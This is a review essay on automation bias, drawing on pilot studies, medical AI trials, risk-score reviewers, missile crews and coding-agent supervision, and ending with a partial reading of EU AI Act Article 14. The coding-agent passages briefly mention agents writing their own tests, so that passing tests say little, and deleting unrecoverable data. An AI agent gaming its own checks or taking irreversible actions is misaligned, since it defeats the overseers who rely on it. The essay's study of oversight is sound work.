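Wiener and Curry's fifteen guidelines begin with making a system's operation easy to interpret, so that pilots can recognise when it goes wrong. They also advised that automation should do the job the way its users want. Older autopilots rocked the wings so much when following radio beacons that many pilots never used that function, even on flights across the country. Wiener and Curry wanted designers to keep peak workload low enough to leave time for monitoring, which pilots tend to put second to more urgent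 tasks. They wanted airlines to train pilots to monitor, evaluate their monitoring, and show them every kind of alert and many of the possible combinations during training. They had not tested this advice, and warned that parts of it conflicted.

### What Boeing 757 pilots said about their workload

In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) followed Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines for three years. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on their workload and errors. According to Rudisill's summary of the study, automation reduced workload when it was already low, as in cruise, and often increased it when it was high, as on approach. Pilots often found it easier to switch off the automation and fly by hand than to reprogram it in a hurry.

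About half of the 757 pilots said that automation had not reduced their workload, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1992). In the laboratory experiments, by contrast, people with more automation tended to report less work, but they rarely had an air traffic controller changing their route while they were trying to land. An overall average can also hide the pattern Wiener found, because cruise takes up much more of a long flight than the approach does.

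In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener writes that the new cockpits required less physical work but more planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives. He thought they created opportunities for new and more serious errors, although the equipment was highly reliable.

*Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* (Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, 1998) reports a survey in which pilots of the 757 and the similar 767 at another airline rated 15 of Wiener's statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers sent out 2,909 questionnaires and got 562 usable replies.

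Overall, these pilots were slightly more positive about automation than Wiener's. They agreed that it helped them do their job (an average of 3.84) but also that it still surprised them (3.37). They tended to disagree with the statement that automation did not reduce their workload (2.69), on which Wiener's pilots had split almost evenly. But they agreed more than Wiener's pilots had that setting up and managing the automation could take more effort than flying by hand. Hutchins and colleagues suggest that busier airspace may have required more reprogramming, or that the two airlines had different policies. The surveys can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because they covered different airlines in different decades.

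Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft reported fewer surprises and fewer modes they did not understand. Experience probably helps, but pilots who disliked the automation may have moved to other aircraft, and four out of five pilots did not reply to the survey. Pilots can also be comfortable with automation without understanding it. In interviews for another study, some pilots called it "magic", and Hutchins and colleagues found a group of answers that fitted this view of automation as something that works well for reasons the pilot doesn't know.

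Hutchins and colleagues also asked pilots whether they always consulted the small display that shows the automation's current mode. Most said they did, but several admitted they did not and wrote in the margin that they knew they should. Others may have given the approved answer, so the survey is better evidence of what pilots think they should check than of what they do check.

### Surprises and mode errors

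In Wiener's survey, about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft said its automation still surprised them, and about 20% said there were modes or features of the flight management system they did not understand. To find out what these surprises were, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline (*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, 1993). The 135 who replied gave ratings much like those of Wiener's pilots and described particular incidents.

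The largest group of problems involved vertical navigation, in which the computer plans and flies the climb and descent. In one incident, a controller held the aircraft at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the pilots did not enter the change in the computer. The aircraft then kept flying level past the point where the computer should have begun the descent. By the time the pilots worked out why, their speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path.

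Another 28 reports concerned mode changes the pilots had not ordered. For example, if an aircraft climbed or descended so steeply that its speed left the permitted range, the computer switched to a different mode, and the aircraft's vertical speed could change dramatically. These changes make mode errors more likely, because a pilot can select the right mode, look away and then act as if it were still on. Pilots also reported trouble entering data in 54 cases, many of which arose because the airline was using three versions of the software at once, each with its own format.

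Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The crews soon mastered the standard procedures, but late in the course many still had trouble with unusual situations. Some could recite how the automatic throttle behaved during takeoff but could not apply that knowledge to an aborted takeoff.

Twenty volunteers flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen were experienced in the aircraft, averaging about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits, and six were finishing their training. Sarter and Woods built the flight around known trouble spots and questioned the pilots during quiet periods.

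| Task | Pilots who got it right, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 |
| Predict both main mode indications during takeoff | 5 |
| Recall the height at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 |

The aborted takeoff shows why such knowledge matters. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle keeps pushing the levers forward to takeoff power, so they will advance again if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. Sixteen pilots left out that step, although three of them realised their mistake when asked about it. Since the pilots only described what they would do, some might have held the levers back in a real emergency.

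The simulation also included a failure of the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display from which the signal's indicator had disappeared. The researchers did not time them exactly, but the delays resemble the omission errors seen in the laboratory.

Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on the mode that would use a new target they had entered, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Experienced pilots also adapted their use of automation to the situation. At low altitude, 13 of them used a simple control panel to join a new course, so they didn't have to look at the computer keypad. At high altitude, where they had time to spare, 11 programmed the computer for an unplanned descent. Sarter and Woods say the trainees tended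 to use the highest level of automation whatever the situation, but their figures show this in only one of three tasks.

Surveys miss much of this ignorance because pilots cannot report gaps they don't know about. One participant told the researchers afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can fly for years using only a few familiar modes, and the situations that expose the gaps are rare. The failure rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to how often pilots get into trouble on ordinary flights.

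### Hand-flying and thinking

Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators would lose both manual skill and knowledge. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested the two separately in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with the automation on, by hand, and by hand using only raw instrument data. They graded the pilots' flying and asked the pilots what they had been thinking about.

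According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising failed instruments.

Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like tying shoes or riding a bicycle, in that people who learn them well tend to keep them. Cognitive skills require a person to stop and think about the situation and past experience. A 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, cited in Gan and Gan's *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), likewise found that unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones.

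Automation may also take away more practice in thinking than in flying by hand. A pilot who lands an otherwise automatic flight by hand still gets some practice at controlling the aircraft. But a moving map always shows the aircraft's position, so the pilot may go months without having to work it out. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who let their minds wander more while the automation was flying did worse on the cognitive tasks. This suggests that pilots can keep some of these skills by closely following what the automation does, although less able pilots may have been more prone to mind-wandering.

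The experiment did not measure the same pilots before and after years of automated flying, so it can't show how much skill any of them lost. Some may never have been very good at navigating without a map.

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precise approach by hand from raw instrument data, and concluded that automation erodes fine motor skills. According to Gan and Gan, recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. The skill loss can be reconciled with Casner and colleagues' results because they counted errors large enough to matter operationally, while Haslbeck and Hoermann tested fine control, which can get worse without producing a dangerous error.

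Pilots' own judgements of their skill are a poor substitute for tests. In a survey of 1,268 airline pilots in the Asia-Pacific region, published in a 1998 Australian report, 43% said their manual flying had declined since they began flying advanced aircraft. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a separate test in which pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but flew every manoeuvre below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate.

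### The US reviews of 1996 and 2013

An FAA team reviewed modern cockpits after the Nagoya crash, drawing on accident and incident reports, published research, and meetings with manufacturers, airlines, pilots' associations and researchers. In its 1996 report, the team identified weaknesses in how well pilots understood the automation, how they chose between levels of it, and how aware they were of its mode and the aircraft's path. It recommended changes to design, certification and training, including clearer information about what the automation was doing. The findings closely match those of Wiener and of Sarter and Woods, but they don't independently confirm them because the team drew on the same body of research.

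A joint government and industry working group returned to the subject in 2013 with an additional source, records from observers who had ridden in cockpits on thousands of ordinary flights. Observers can see how often crews make errors that never lead to an incident report, and how often the crews catch those errors. The group concluded that pilots routinely deal with problems that could otherwise become dangerous, and that the aviation system relies on them to do so.

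Besides mode confusion and excessive reliance on automation, the group found that pilots made mistakes programming the flight management system. It recommended more hand-flying practice, better training in the automatic systems, and airline policies centred on managing the aircraft's path, whichever equipment is flying it.

Line observation has limits too. Pilots know that someone is watching and may be more careful than usual. An observer can record that a crew failed to call out a mode change, but usually can't tell whether the pilots noticed the change. Researchers also can't tell from these records whether automation caused an error, since crews choose when to use it and may fly by hand in easier conditions.

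### Rules and advice on manual flying

In early 2013, months before the working group reported, the FAA encouraged airlines to include manual flying in both training and ordinary flights. It cited an increase in handling errors and said that continuous use of automation does not reinforce flying skills. But Gan and Gan report that in 2016 the US transport department's inspector general found the FAA had no process for making sure that pilots trained to use automation also stayed proficient in manual flight, and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew manually.

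US rules require an airline pilot to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. A pilot could meet this rule without navigating from raw data. Casner's results suggest that switching off the autopilot while keeping the map and computed guidance would leave much the same gap.

A working group formed in 2018 sent the FAA further recommendations, and the agency published draft guidance for comment in February 2022. The final version, FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), appeared that November. It covers manual flying, managing automated systems, monitoring by pilots, and managing the aircraft's energy (its combination of speed and height). Covering these topics together makes sense because pilots who regularly fly by hand still need to notice when the automation is flying the wrong path. The circular recommends practices but does not itself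 set a new minimum amount of manual flying.

In June 2026 the FAA issued *Always Put Your Flightpath First*, a safety notice promoting a video for helicopter pilots. It describes an experienced pilot who looks down to check a logbook at night and drifts towards rising ground. The notice says the same principles apply to other pilots, but it is general safety information and does not replace the 2022 guidance for airlines.

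### Flying with one pilot at the controls

Regulators have also had to consider whether an airliner still needs two pilots at the controls. European rules require two in any jet airliner. Manufacturers proposed that on long flights one pilot could fly alone in cruise while the other slept, so that each flight would need fewer pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether this arrangement, or flying with a single pilot throughout, could be as safe as flying with two.

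Zon and Roelen (2025) assess the first idea in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, using interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an Airbus A320 simulator to test fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking. The other, described in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), used an A350 simulator to test normal flight and equipment failures.

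A pilot flying alone has no colleague to check their work. In one scenario, the pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Zon and Roelen think software could take over some predictable checks, but not all. The pilot would have to do the rest alone, and people easily overlook their own mistakes.

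The sleeping pilot is not an immediate replacement, since earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. The A320 experiment found no effect on performance, but it had few participants. In the A350 experiment, most participants found it hard to follow a rule that kept the newly woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time, especially when that pilot was the captain. Crews in the A320 experiment also struggled to work as a team again after an interrupted rest, partly because the returning pilot had not been following the flight.

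Someone or something must also notice if the pilot flying falls ill. In an earlier simulation, a second pilot took an average of 90 seconds to do so. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors were not accurate enough to match a colleague, who can notice sweating or odd decisions and ask what is wrong. The pilot would also have to stay strapped in for two to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots average only a little over two hours between toilet breaks.

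The researchers concluded that, with current cockpits, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). EASA paused the work and said it would need more research and new technology before it could recommend single-pilot operations on large airliners. The conclusion does not prove that flying with one pilot is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some systems meant to support the lone pilot, so the researchers could not assess how well those systems would work.

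Skitka found that pairs of students were no better than students working alone at catching an automated aid's errors, but she tested only that task. An airline's second pilot also shares the work in an emergency, questions the first pilot's decisions, and takes over if the first pilot collapses. A regulator that wanted to remove the second pilot would have to replace each of these functions, including those that no laboratory task has measured.

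## Studies of people supervising algorithms outside the cockpit

Most people who supervise algorithms outside the cockpit have no equivalent of a second pilot to check their decisions. A radiologist reads a scan alongside an AI's marks, a caseworker decides about a family with a risk score on the screen, and a programmer lets software agents change code. Medicine offers the best evidence on whether such people make the same errors as pilots, because researchers often know the correct diagnosis and can deliberately show participants a wrong one.

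### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They rated each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, after seeing a rating they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had chosen those ratings themselves. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

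| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped the radiologists, whereas in Mosier's 1998 study the more experienced pilots made more omission errors. This may be because radiologists gain experience by reading images, which is the skill needed to catch a wrong suggestion, while airline pilots gain much of theirs by watching automation work.

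The table makes wrong suggestions look more harmful than they were. Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so part of the gap exists because correct suggestions helped the readers. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 cases is a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings.

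*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) had nine readers look for bulges in the brain's arteries on 20 scans, once with an AI's marks and once without. On scans where the AI had marked harmless anatomy, inexperienced readers saw nothing suspicious in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

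An AI can also mislead by failing to mark something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them.

These were omission errors like those in the cockpit, but the readers had no other task to distract them. In Parasuraman's 1993 experiment, people easily caught the automation's failures when monitoring was their only task. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that also found automation bias in single-task medical work, such as reading heart traces already interpreted by a computer. Competing tasks therefore can't be the whole explanation. Unlike a needle in the red, a faint tumour can leave a reader unsure even after looking at it,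 and the reader may dismiss it because the AI didn't flag it.

People may defer to human advice in much the same way. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

In a working screening programme, AI's help with detection can still outweigh the cancers readers miss because of it. In Sweden's MASAI trial of 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists, and reduced the reading work by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of harmless tumours.

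### Doctors advised by language models

A full diagnosis written in fluent prose by a language model is harder to check than a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

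Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference averaged 14 points across all six cases. If all of the harm came from the three flawed cases, physicians lost an average of about 28 points on each.

Because everyone in the trial had taken the course, the result doesn't show that training is useless. Like Skitka's training, the course may have reduced errors without eliminating them.

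*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that cites its sources. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw the model's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

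The citations affected how well physicians resisted bad advice. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, physicians who saw no support in the citations kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a citation supported the model kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so some physicians may have judged a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Even so, the physicians who deferred had looked at evidence first, as an instruction to verify would require, but the model had selected that evidence.

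### Endoscopists after working with AI

Endoscopists search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and software can now mark suspicious tissue on the live video. In a trial of 685 patients, it raised the share of procedures in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined how endoscopists who have worked with such software perform without it. According to Sánchez, they studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unassisted procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

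This is more direct evidence of lost skill than the tests of airline pilots, which did not measure skill in the same workplace before and after automation. But the periods studied were short, and differences in patients or season may account for some of the drop.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, and the researchers counted how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

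| Endoscopists | Before the software | While using it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced group while it was on, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it. However, the margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study, so the studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Norwegian endoscopists also knew that the software had been removed, while the Polish centres were still using it for other patients, which may have encouraged different habits.

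Learning with computer-aided detection software may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who had learned with it got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six endoscopists.

### Officials and risk scores

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in public decisions in a series of experiments in the Netherlands. Participants assessed teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in the first experiment, with 605 people, or the second, with 904.

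The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. In a third experiment, 1,345 civil servants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and no more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to the minority. They took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

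These experiments could only detect *extra* deference to algorithms. They would have found none if people followed wrong predictions from both sources equally often, so the result doesn't contradict the mammography study. The selective agreement is more worrying for human oversight, because governments often rely on an official to catch discrimination. A reviewer whose stereotypes match an algorithm's bias will tend to approve the errors the review is meant to stop. That reviewer may still overrule the algorithm often in other cases, so counting overrides would not reveal the problem.

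Officials can also catch an algorithm's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) is a study of staff at a US child-abuse hotline who used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a fault made the tool display wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. These were real decisions, and staff could compare the score with what the caller had told them.

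### Missile crews and cadets

Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared how the US Army used its Patriot system and how the US Navy used its similar Aegis system. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire with or without a person's approval.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgement. Patriot also had a strong reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in a mode that required human approval, and an operator approved a target that the system had misidentified.

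According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the operators followed the system although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. This looks like strong automation bias, but they had so little time to decide that they may not have been able to act on their doubts.

The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify each radar track, even when the Aegis combat system could do it automatically. A training manual warns them that the equipment may be faulty. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

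Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's rules and training can push operators towards trusting the machine or themselves. That is plausible, but two sets of accidents fifteen years apart are weak evidence without a count of the targets each service identified correctly. The Navy manual dates from 1991, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned by 1988.

One experiment gives some evidence that training matters. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice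 was right.

Cadets changed their answers about half as often as civilians. They changed them more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of the time, compared with 4.6%), while civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. The researchers attribute these differences to military education and familiarity with AI. But the cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in practice rounds, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than guessing. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice, so part of the difference may come from skill at the task rather than a better understanding of AI.

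According to the cadet study, US units using the Maven Smart System, which helps find targets, needed only 20 people for work comparable to that of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 war. To keep scrutiny at the old level, each of those 20 would have to check as much as a hundred people did. Early reports that Israeli analysts spent only seconds approving targets from a system called Lavender raised a similar worry, though according to the cadet study those reports are probably wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the reports are right, the army's use of the system is to blame, not automation bias.

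### Programmers and their agents

A programmer using a coding agent describes a task, and the agent edits files and runs commands, sometimes for many minutes. The programmer can approve each action or let the agent proceed. These options correspond roughly to Billings's management by consent and management by exception.

Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, published figures in February 2026 on how people supervise it. New users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

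Experienced users would probably interrupt less if they had simply become complacent. They seem to have stopped inspecting every step and started watching for signs of trouble, much as pilots did when flight management systems arrived. But the figures don't show how many harmful actions either group missed. Experienced users may also assign harder tasks, which would need more interruptions, and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

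Gan and Gan cite 2026 interviews in which developers said that checking an agent's code can be difficult, and an experiment in which AI assistance affected how well people learned a new programming library. They also use a mathematical model to show how better automated checking can leave people less able to catch errors themselves. In their example, an organisation with an excellent automatic checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works. Because human skill then adds so little, the organisation stops paying for practice, and when the checker first fails, its staff catch only 21.5%. With a poorer checker, the staff stay in practice and catch 75%. The percentages are illustrative, but a cost-conscious firm could make this choice without anyone being careless.

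### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed human judgement.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the reverse in six experiments, where lay people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. One possible explanation for the conflicting studies is that people trust algorithms until they see one fail. If so, whether supervisors trust an algorithm too little or too much will depend on whether its mistakes are obvious or hidden.

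Either tendency can make a person working with an AI less accurate than the AI alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments that tested people, AI and combinations of the two. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to outperform the person when the person was better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI when the AI was better.

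Later evidence from medicine mostly fits. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for difficult written cases. Those physicians scored 76%, the others 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two more randomised trials. In both, AI help improved physicians' performance but did not make them reliably better than the AI alone.

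The counts in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues imply that the language model alone was right in about 87.5% of decisions, compared with 82.6% for the physicians who used it. Physicians kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 61 times and gave up a right answer after wrong advice 17 times. They therefore lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice, although the paper's title mentions only false reliance.

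These results don't show which error is worse. Rejecting a correction leaves the patient where they would have been without the AI, while accepting a wrong suggestion can harm a patient whose doctor had been right. Accuracy on written cases is also weak evidence of what happens when the system fails completely. But a rule that only made people more suspicious of AI would probably have lowered the physicians' scores in this study.

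People with little expertise seem to gain the most from deferring to an algorithm, but the same habit harms them when the algorithm is wrong. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial with 68 medical students, those using a language model named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% without it. However, the inexperienced radiologists were also the least able to resist wrong suggestions.

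### How far the cockpit's conditions hold elsewhere

Pilots work under conditions that should help them catch errors, but they still miss some. People who supervise algorithms in other fields lack several of these conditions. The table gives typical cases, which vary by employer and country.

| Condition in the cockpit | Benefits officer | Radiologist | Supervisor of software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
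| Independent instruments | Partly: the case file, often the algorithm's own source | Yes: the image | Partly: the code and separate tests |
| Licensing | Rarely | Yes, for medicine but seldom for the AI | No |
| Recurrent training with failures | Rarely | Some, seldom with AI failures | Rarely |
| Thoroughly tested equipment | Varies widely | Often, but not always where it is used | Tested, but changes often |
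| Quick feedback | No | Rarely | Yes for crashes, no for hidden flaws |
| Shared fate | No | No | Sometimes, if their own systems break |

Supervisors differ in how much independent information they have for checking an algorithm. The hotline staff could compare a wrong score with the caller's account. A benefits officer who sees only the score and the data behind it has much less to compare it with, and will probably approve wrong scores however conscientious they are. A radiologist always has the image, so their errors are more likely to come from deference or inattention. When an agent writes both the code and its tests, a passing test provides little independent evidence, just as the dermatology model's citations did.

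A second source can help if it differs from the first. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in half the cases. Some also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case, based on three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others. Unlike Skitka's constant "Verify" label, the traffic light could distinguish good advice from bad, unless all the models made the same mistake.

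Programmers' warning systems can also fail silently, as the alarm on Northwest 255 did. Gan and Gan note that code can compile normally even when the program that scans it for flaws has failed to analyse it. A supervisor who treats the absence of warnings as a pass would then make an omission error.

A licensed radiologist has shown that they can read images without help, a skill comparable to a pilot's ability to fly by hand. People who supervise software agents may never have had to show that they can do the agents' work themselves, so their ability to catch errors should vary more from person to person. The studies of radiologists suggest that the least skilled supervisors will follow wrong advice most often.

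People also need regular practice to keep their skills. US nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, and they take an operating test every year. An employer without a comparable rule will not know how much skill its staff have lost until it needs that skill. Researchers found the Polish endoscopy result only because the centres already recorded how often doctors detected adenomas. Few benefits offices or software teams keep a similar record of the errors their reviewers catch unaided.

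Pilots usually have good reason to trust an airliner because its equipment has been tested, although certification failed with the 737 MAX. By contrast, hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening response to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays found that it had caught only 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so an individual doctor could not easily have discovered how often the model was wrong.

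Some faults show up only when many cases are compared. One commercial program selected patients for extra care using past spending as a measure of illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program selected too few Black patients. Someone reviewing a single patient's score would see nothing wrong with it. People who review cases individually are therefore likely to miss systematic errors, even if they are good at catching isolated ones.

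Developers replace the models underlying agents every few months, so a supervisor's experience with an agent may be out of date. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to other systems, which could be less capable.

**Feedback.** When an aircraft leaves its assigned altitude, the instruments show it within seconds. A radiologist may not learn of a missed cancer for a year or more, if at all. A benefits officer hears through appeals from some of the people they wrongly refuse, but seldom from anyone they wrongly pay, so the officer could learn to doubt refusals and never approvals. Programmers see at once when software crashes, but a security flaw may stay hidden until someone exploits it. They will therefore probably learn quickly when to distrust an agent about whether code runs, but slowly or not at all about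 whether it is safe.

Pilots share the fate of their aircraft, so one who misses a fault may die as a result. That danger clearly isn't enough to keep people attentive. In 2016 a Tesla driver was killed while watching a film with the car's Autopilot on, after ignoring several alerts to put his hands on the wheel. Tesla drivers also need no special licence or training for the system, so the case shows only that self-preservation can't replace the other conditions.

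When the harm falls on someone else, a supervisor has less reason to doubt the computer. The British Post Office prosecuted 736 people who ran local branches, on the evidence of a faulty accounting system that showed money missing. To accept the system's figures, the Post Office had to believe that hundreds of branch managers had committed theft and fraud. Kahn and colleagues count this as automation bias, although the Post Office may have had other motives for believing the figures, such as protecting its reputation.

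People who supervise algorithms on the ground have an advantage over pilots because they can often stop work. A benefits officer can put a doubtful case aside, a radiologist can ask a colleague, and a programmer can halt an agent and restore the previous version of the code. Slow takeovers, which contributed to the loss of Air France 447, should therefore matter less in these jobs. The advantage disappears if an employer's quota leaves no time to set cases aside, or if the agent has already deleted data that nobody can recover.

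## Rules and designs meant to make human oversight work

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, names automation bias in Article 14, which sets rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include AI used in hiring, public benefits, policing and border control, and AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products. Most of the duties in Article 14 fall on providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, and fewer fall on deployers, the organisations that use it.

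### Article 14, clause by clause

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Billings asked much the same of aircraft designers. The article doesn't define "effectively" or specify what share of errors overseers should catch.

Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It is meant particularly for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. Using people as a backstop is reasonable, but it leaves them with the rarest errors, and they wait longer between faults as the provider does everything else better. In 1951, Fitts and colleagues advised against giving people this kind of job.

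Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, a provider might make the software show the evidence behind a score and tell hospitals that only a radiologist should review the score.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

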